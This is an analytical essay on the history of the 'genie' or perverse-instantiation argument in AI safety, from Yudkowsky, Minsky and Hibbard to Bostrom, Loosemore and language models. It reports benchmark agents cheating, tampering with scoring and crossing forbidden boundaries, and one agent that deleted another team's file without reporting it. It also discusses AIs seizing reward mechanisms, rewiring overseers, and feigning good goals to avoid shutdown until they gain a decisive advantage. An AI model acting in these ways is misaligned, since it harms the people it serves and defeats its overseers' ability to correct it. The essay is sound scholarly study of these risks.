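By 2023, language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language, seemed to have part of what the Outcome Pump lacks. Anyone could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's model of that year, whether an outcome was good or bad and usually get a sensible answer. It also generally did what users meant, even when their words could be read in a sillier way. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that people at MIRI should therefore think AI safety somewhat easier than they once had.

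Barnett disputed the claim that it would be hard to specify a function that rates outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. He said this was different from expecting machines to be unable to understand human values, which MIRI had never done. A machine might understand values and still lie about them or say nothing, whereas GPT-4 gave its ratings to anyone who asked. He thought this standard was fair because Yudkowsky refers in his essay to the judgments "you would make", which are those of an ordinary person. In his view, the complexity of value shows that a machine must learn human values because nobody can write them all down, but it is little evidence of how hard the learning will be.

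In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of his essay. He complained that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. The example was not literally about an AI, he wrote, and its point was the complexity of the values themselves. That complexity matters for what people must get a superintelligence to want, whatever it is able to understand. (He and others had argued over genies that understand but do not care in 2012 and 2013.)

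The note describes the essay correctly. The pump understands nothing, so its failure cannot be a prediction that intelligent machines would understand too little. But the pump's user has to write down everything that matters, and Barnett thought this picture of the problem was out of date.

Barnett answered in October 2024 that he had never made the mistake described in the note. He disputed only how people had used the parable in a larger argument. If an AI's makers had a reliable function for rating outcomes, he said, they could connect it to the AI directly, and the AI would only have to care about the function, not about something as complicated as human values. Yudkowsky replied that a function has to exist as some physical thing. If it were a person pressing a button, the AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. He added that even a perfect function would leave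 human values as complex as before. Barnett was more hopeful that people could keep control of the ratings, partly because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one.

The two positions can be compared by connecting GPT-4 to the Outcome Pump, so that the pump favours outcomes by GPT-4's rating instead of by distance. GPT-4 would give the explosion a terrible rating, so the mother would probably be all right in the story as Yudkowsky told it. This improves on the photograph and the scanners, and it supports Barnett. But with a steep enough function, the pump would favour any outcome that GPT-4 mistakenly rated slightly above a real rescue, even if that outcome was extremely unlikely to begin with. For example, a faulty scanner might report a perfect rescue. Better ratings make such mistakes rarer, but a steep function can still pick out the ones that remain.

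Language models now carry out tasks as agents, so testers can count how often they cheat. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

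That agent did free up space, so it carried out a literal wish. The low rates support Barnett's view that models can usually do what people mean, while the high ones show that not every recent model does so reliably. But the results do little to settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky. As Faisal explains, the test also counts agents that tamper with the scoring or cross a forbidden boundary, neither of which has to involve a badly worded request. We also can't tell from a cheating rate whether an agent misunderstood the task or understood it and cheated anyway. And the tasks are ordinary, whereas Yudkowsky worried most about genies that could find plans no human would think of.

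## The Friendly AI writings that Bostrom drew on

The bibliography of *Superintelligence* includes several works on Friendly AI by Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI, as well as Wiener's 1960 article and an afterword by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to have goals that are good for humans, and for the study of how to build one. Bostrom does not list Yudkowsky's essay on the Outcome Pump.

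### Minsky's three risks

Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote his afterword for *True Names*, a science-fiction story by Vernor Vinge. In a version dated October 1984, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step. Instead, they would state their intentions in words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code.

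Minsky thought it would be risky to leave the choice of means to a servant, human or programmed, because people may find out too late that the servant misread their goals. The more methods they allow, the greater the risk. His examples are Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw". "The Monkey's Paw" fits best, because the father did not say how his wish should be granted.

Minsky also warned that people deceive themselves when they think they know what they want and just can't express it clearly. He denied that anyone has such "pure and unmixed wishes". This is a problem for Wiener's advice to make sure that a machine's purpose is the one people really desire, because better wording will not be enough if their desires are confused or contradictory. Minsky suggested that the natural first wish would be to ask the genie what one wants most.

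He worried most about programs that make themselves more powerful. He wrote that even slight carelessness in their design could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours. He gave no argument for this, only examples from fiction, such as Arthur C. Clarke's computer HAL. He also didn't explain how a misread wish would turn into a struggle for control.

### Fred's two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to describe a genie that would be safe to use. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request but leave him disappointed. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky advises anyone who finds a genie's bottle to lock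 it away unless the genie pays attention to volition.

The Outcome Pump's user described the rescue from the burning building badly, whereas Fred names exactly the box he has chosen but is wrong about what is in it. Midas made the same kind of mistake as Fred. A genie therefore needs to do more than understand the words of a request.

Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were", as far as their wishes would then agree. He did not know how to calculate this, and called the method "something complicated". He suggested that the less a person could understand their extrapolated wishes, the less the AI should rely on them, especially as a reason to act. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp. That is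 a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He also suggested that a young Friendly AI should call a programmer or shut down safely if people's wishes are too chaotic to predict.

All these precautions assume that someone can build an AI that follows them. Yudkowsky thought this was harder than choosing the goal, and gave two examples of how it could go wrong. An AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An AI that people reward by pressing a button might do the same with ever-larger numbers recording its total reward. Bostrom later used both goals.

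### The dispute over smiling faces

The smile example became associated with a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to give intelligent machines an innate love of humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values.

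Yudkowsky (2006) criticised this in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. He used it to illustrate technical failure, in which code does not do what its author thinks it does. A network trained to tell smiles from frowns might also classify a molecular picture of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence whose goal was defined by that network might then fill the galaxy with such pictures. Yudkowsky compared this to a story about US Army researchers whose network seemed to have learned to spot camouflaged tanks but had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He later said he had never found an original source for the story, so it can illustrate the problem but is not evidence for it.

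Hibbard (2006) objected at once in an e-mail headed *Re: Two draft papers*, writing that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than a human and that tiny pictures would not fool. By 2004 he had also changed his proposal so that the machine would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and the people it currently recognised would confirm or correct its judgments. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky contradicted himself by imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a face.

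A more accurate recogniser may help less than Hibbard expected. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If a tiny smiley needs 7,000 atoms, the same matter would make 10²⁴ of them. If the recogniser gave each one only a billionth of the score of a real smile, and the AI maximised the total, the smileys would still score 10¹⁵ times as much as one smiling person. Hibbard's recogniser would have to give them a score of almost exactly zero, and do the same for every other imitation the AI could invent that takes little matter to make.

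Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), which Loosemore quotes at length and attacks in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). Yudkowsky argued that even if the designers somehow ruled out every tiny face and doll, the AI would still turn all available matter into smiling human faces. This argument answers Hibbard better than the smiley example does, because the AI recognises smiles correctly and the result is still terrible.

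The 2011 paper also considers an AI whose goal is to make its programmers satisfied with its code. Rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than any improvement to the code. The same objection applies to Hibbard's revised proposal, because a powerful machine could change the people whose agreement is supposed to correct it.

### The Golem Genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) ask whether moral philosophy could supply a safer wish. They imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told. Its "superpower" lets it find methods nobody expects, and its "literalness" means it recognises only precise rules and values.

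Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm then consider several theories. If the genie has to maximise pleasure, it may fill the universe with tiny minds that replay one perfect moment. If "pleasure" means a certain kind of activity in human brains, the genie may alter people so that they feel pleasure while lying still on the ground. If it has to minimise suffering, it can painlessly kill everyone. If it has to satisfy people's current desires, it may find changing those desires easier than building a world that satisfies them.

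The Outcome Pump's user in Yudkowsky's story of the fire had only a crude measure of distance, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm consider moral theories that philosophers have spent centuries refining. But the failures they describe depend on the genie taking its instructions literally, which they assume, and pursuing a single principle to the limit. These failures do not show that every moral theory would fail. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend further work on theories of what people would want under ideal conditions, which include Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

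### Bostrom's five goals

On pages 120–122 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom turns this material into a series of goals, each with its perverse instantiation. The table lists each one beside its closest match in the earlier works.

| Final goal | Perverse instantiation | Closest earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Make us smile | Paralyse the facial muscles into a smile | Tiny smiley faces, in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper and 2008 chapter |
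| Make us smile without directly interfering with the facial muscles | Stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles | The ban on explosions in the Outcome Pump essay |
| Make us happy | Put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres | The altered brains in Muehlhauser and Helm |
| Avoid the pangs of a bad conscience | Remove whatever produces the AI's guilt | No close match |
| Maximise the future reward signal | Seize the signal and hold it at its maximum | The reward button in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper |

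Bostrom chooses his goals systematically. An AI banned from interfering with the muscles can interfere with the brain instead, so he changes the goal from outward signs to happiness itself. He then notes that electrodes would be an inefficient way to provide it. The AI could copy people's minds into a computer and replay a minute of drugged bliss forever, if the copies counted as "us". This closely resembles the looping minds of the Golem Genie. The goal of avoiding guilt is meant to give the AI a conscience, but an AI that can edit itself can remove the guilt and continue as before.

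Bostrom added the name "perverse instantiation" and the connection between the examples and his theory of how an AI could take over. A trainer can use rewards to make a weaker AI behave well, because pleasing the trainer is the AI's best way to get them. Once the AI has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete control of the world, it can get more reward by seizing the reward mechanism. Good behaviour during training is therefore poor evidence of what the AI will do later.

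Bostrom treats perverse instantiation as one kind of "malignant failure", a failure that ends in human extinction or something comparably final. *Superintelligence 12* notes in its summary that such a failure leaves no second try and can happen only in a project that has otherwise succeeded, because only a very capable AI could cause it. Wiener had worried about machines that people could not stop in time. Bostrom adds that a machine might make itself impossible to stop because people who could switch it off or change its goal would threaten that goal.

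Yudkowsky connected a bad wish with extinction before Bostrom did. His 2004 paper discusses designs that would wipe out humanity, and his 2008 chapter describes an AI that works well during development and fails after it becomes more powerful than its programmers. Bostrom explained more fully how this change in power would change the AI's behaviour.

### Who read whom

Bostrom certainly used Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. He co-edited the book it appeared in, and in the 2006 draft Yudkowsky thanks him for comments. He also cites it in the notes to the chapter of *Superintelligence* that contains the five goals. Bostrom discusses coherent extrapolated volition at length in his thirteenth chapter. His bibliography lists the 2011 paper and the Golem Genie, but that alone does not show which of his examples came from them.

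Bostrom quotes Wiener's conditional warning in an endnote to the book's first chapter, as an exception to the AI pioneers' general lack of concern. The same note mentions Minsky's afterword. Bostrom therefore knew Wiener's argument, but the notes to the chapter on perverse instantiation don't cite Wiener, so we can't show that Bostrom had the argument in mind when he wrote about the smiles.

The only evidence that Bostrom drew on the Outcome Pump essay is a resemblance. On page 154 he describes how selection for small groups of flour beetles produced cannibalism, an example Yudkowsky's essay also uses. But Bostrom could have found the beetles in the biological literature, or Yudkowsky could have told him about them, since the two wrote a paper together that Muehlhauser and Helm cited in 2012 as forthcoming. Bostrom had also used the language of wishes before Yudkowsky wrote about Fred. In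 his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he advised people to be careful what they wished for from a superintelligence, because they might get it.

Yudkowsky does not seem to have started from Wiener either. In the 2006 draft he wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on the global risks of AI. In July 2013 a contributor to LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, posted extracts from Wiener's article, struck by how much they overlapped with the site's themes and with the essay on wishes. One reader's surprise is weak evidence, but it suggests that some people there did not know Wiener's work. Minsky was better known at MIRI by then. Muehlhauser and Helm quote his afterword at length in a footnote, though they leave out the sentence about the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw.

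### Would a superintelligence know what we meant?

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, replied the same year that such a machine made no sense. He argued that if it could outwit the whole human race, it could surely see that people screaming at it to stop were not getting what they asked for.

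Loosemore developed the objection in his 2014 paper, arguing that an intelligent machine would know its concepts are vague, its knowledge may be out of date and its reasoning can go wrong. If its programmers told it that the drip was the result of a design error, it should take them seriously. To answer "I don't care", it would have to treat its own conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. Loosemore predicted that it would notice this contradiction and redesign itself to take more of the context into account, as he thinks human minds do.

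Rob Bensinger replied on LessWrong in September 2013 that "the genie knows, but doesn't care," which became a slogan. A superintelligence could understand human wishes better than people do and still have some other goal. Bensinger's main point was that programmers would start with a seed AI, a simpler program that improves itself, and would have to give it a goal before it was intelligent enough to help them choose one. They could tell it to become friendly later, but they would first have to define "friendly" in code, and any mistake in that code would shape everything the AI became. Loosemore complained that this missed his point. He was asking why anyone expected a machine to reason absurdly about happiness but brilliantly about everything else, and he had never said that a machine too stupid to understand friendliness would be too stupid to be dangerous.

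But the machine need not have an absurd idea of happiness. If its goal is the largest possible amount of pleasure, the drip may be an excellent plan, and the programmers' protests show only that they wanted something different. If Samuel's checkers program, with the sign reversed so that it learned to lose its pieces, could also have read his paper, it would have known that he wanted it to win, but its scoring would have given it no reason to try.

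Loosemore's prediction that the machine would repair itself has the same weakness. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky discusses old magazine covers on which insect-like aliens carry off human women. He grants that advanced aliens could re-engineer themselves to prefer soft skin, but answers that an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want to. Loosemore is right that designers could build a machine that treats people's objections as evidence about its goal, and Russell later proposed one. But Loosemore does not show that every intelligent machine would work that way.

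Bostrom gives the same reply as Bensinger in his own words on page 121, and adds that the AI might find out what its programmers meant in order to pretend to care about it. Until the AI had a decisive strategic advantage, the pretence would make them less likely to shut it down or change its goal. If so, sensible answers from an AI would not show that it had the right goal.

The reply is sound, because knowing what someone wants does not mean wanting it too. But Bensinger and Bostrom both picture programmers who have to write the goal before the machine can understand it. Bostrom says that a goal such as happiness would require them to define the concept for the seed AI. Language models have largely reversed that order. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that they first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they must understand ideas such as honesty and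 helpfulness very early. Developers can then use that understanding when they train the model's behaviour. In 2022, for example, researchers at Anthropic trained a model partly on an AI's judgments of which answers best fitted a written list of principles, which nobody had to define in code.

This removes the strongest reason for thinking that the goal must be crude. Training may still fail to give the model the intended goal, because, as the same essay acknowledges, a model can know what these concepts mean without being motivated by them. Training rewards answers that a person or another model approves of, and a model that cares about approval may give the same answers as one that cares about honesty. Hibbard's proposal had a similar gap between happiness and its signs, though today's models are much better at recognising what people mean than anything he could have built in 2001. Barnett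 and Yudkowsky's later disagreement is partly about whether that improvement is enough.
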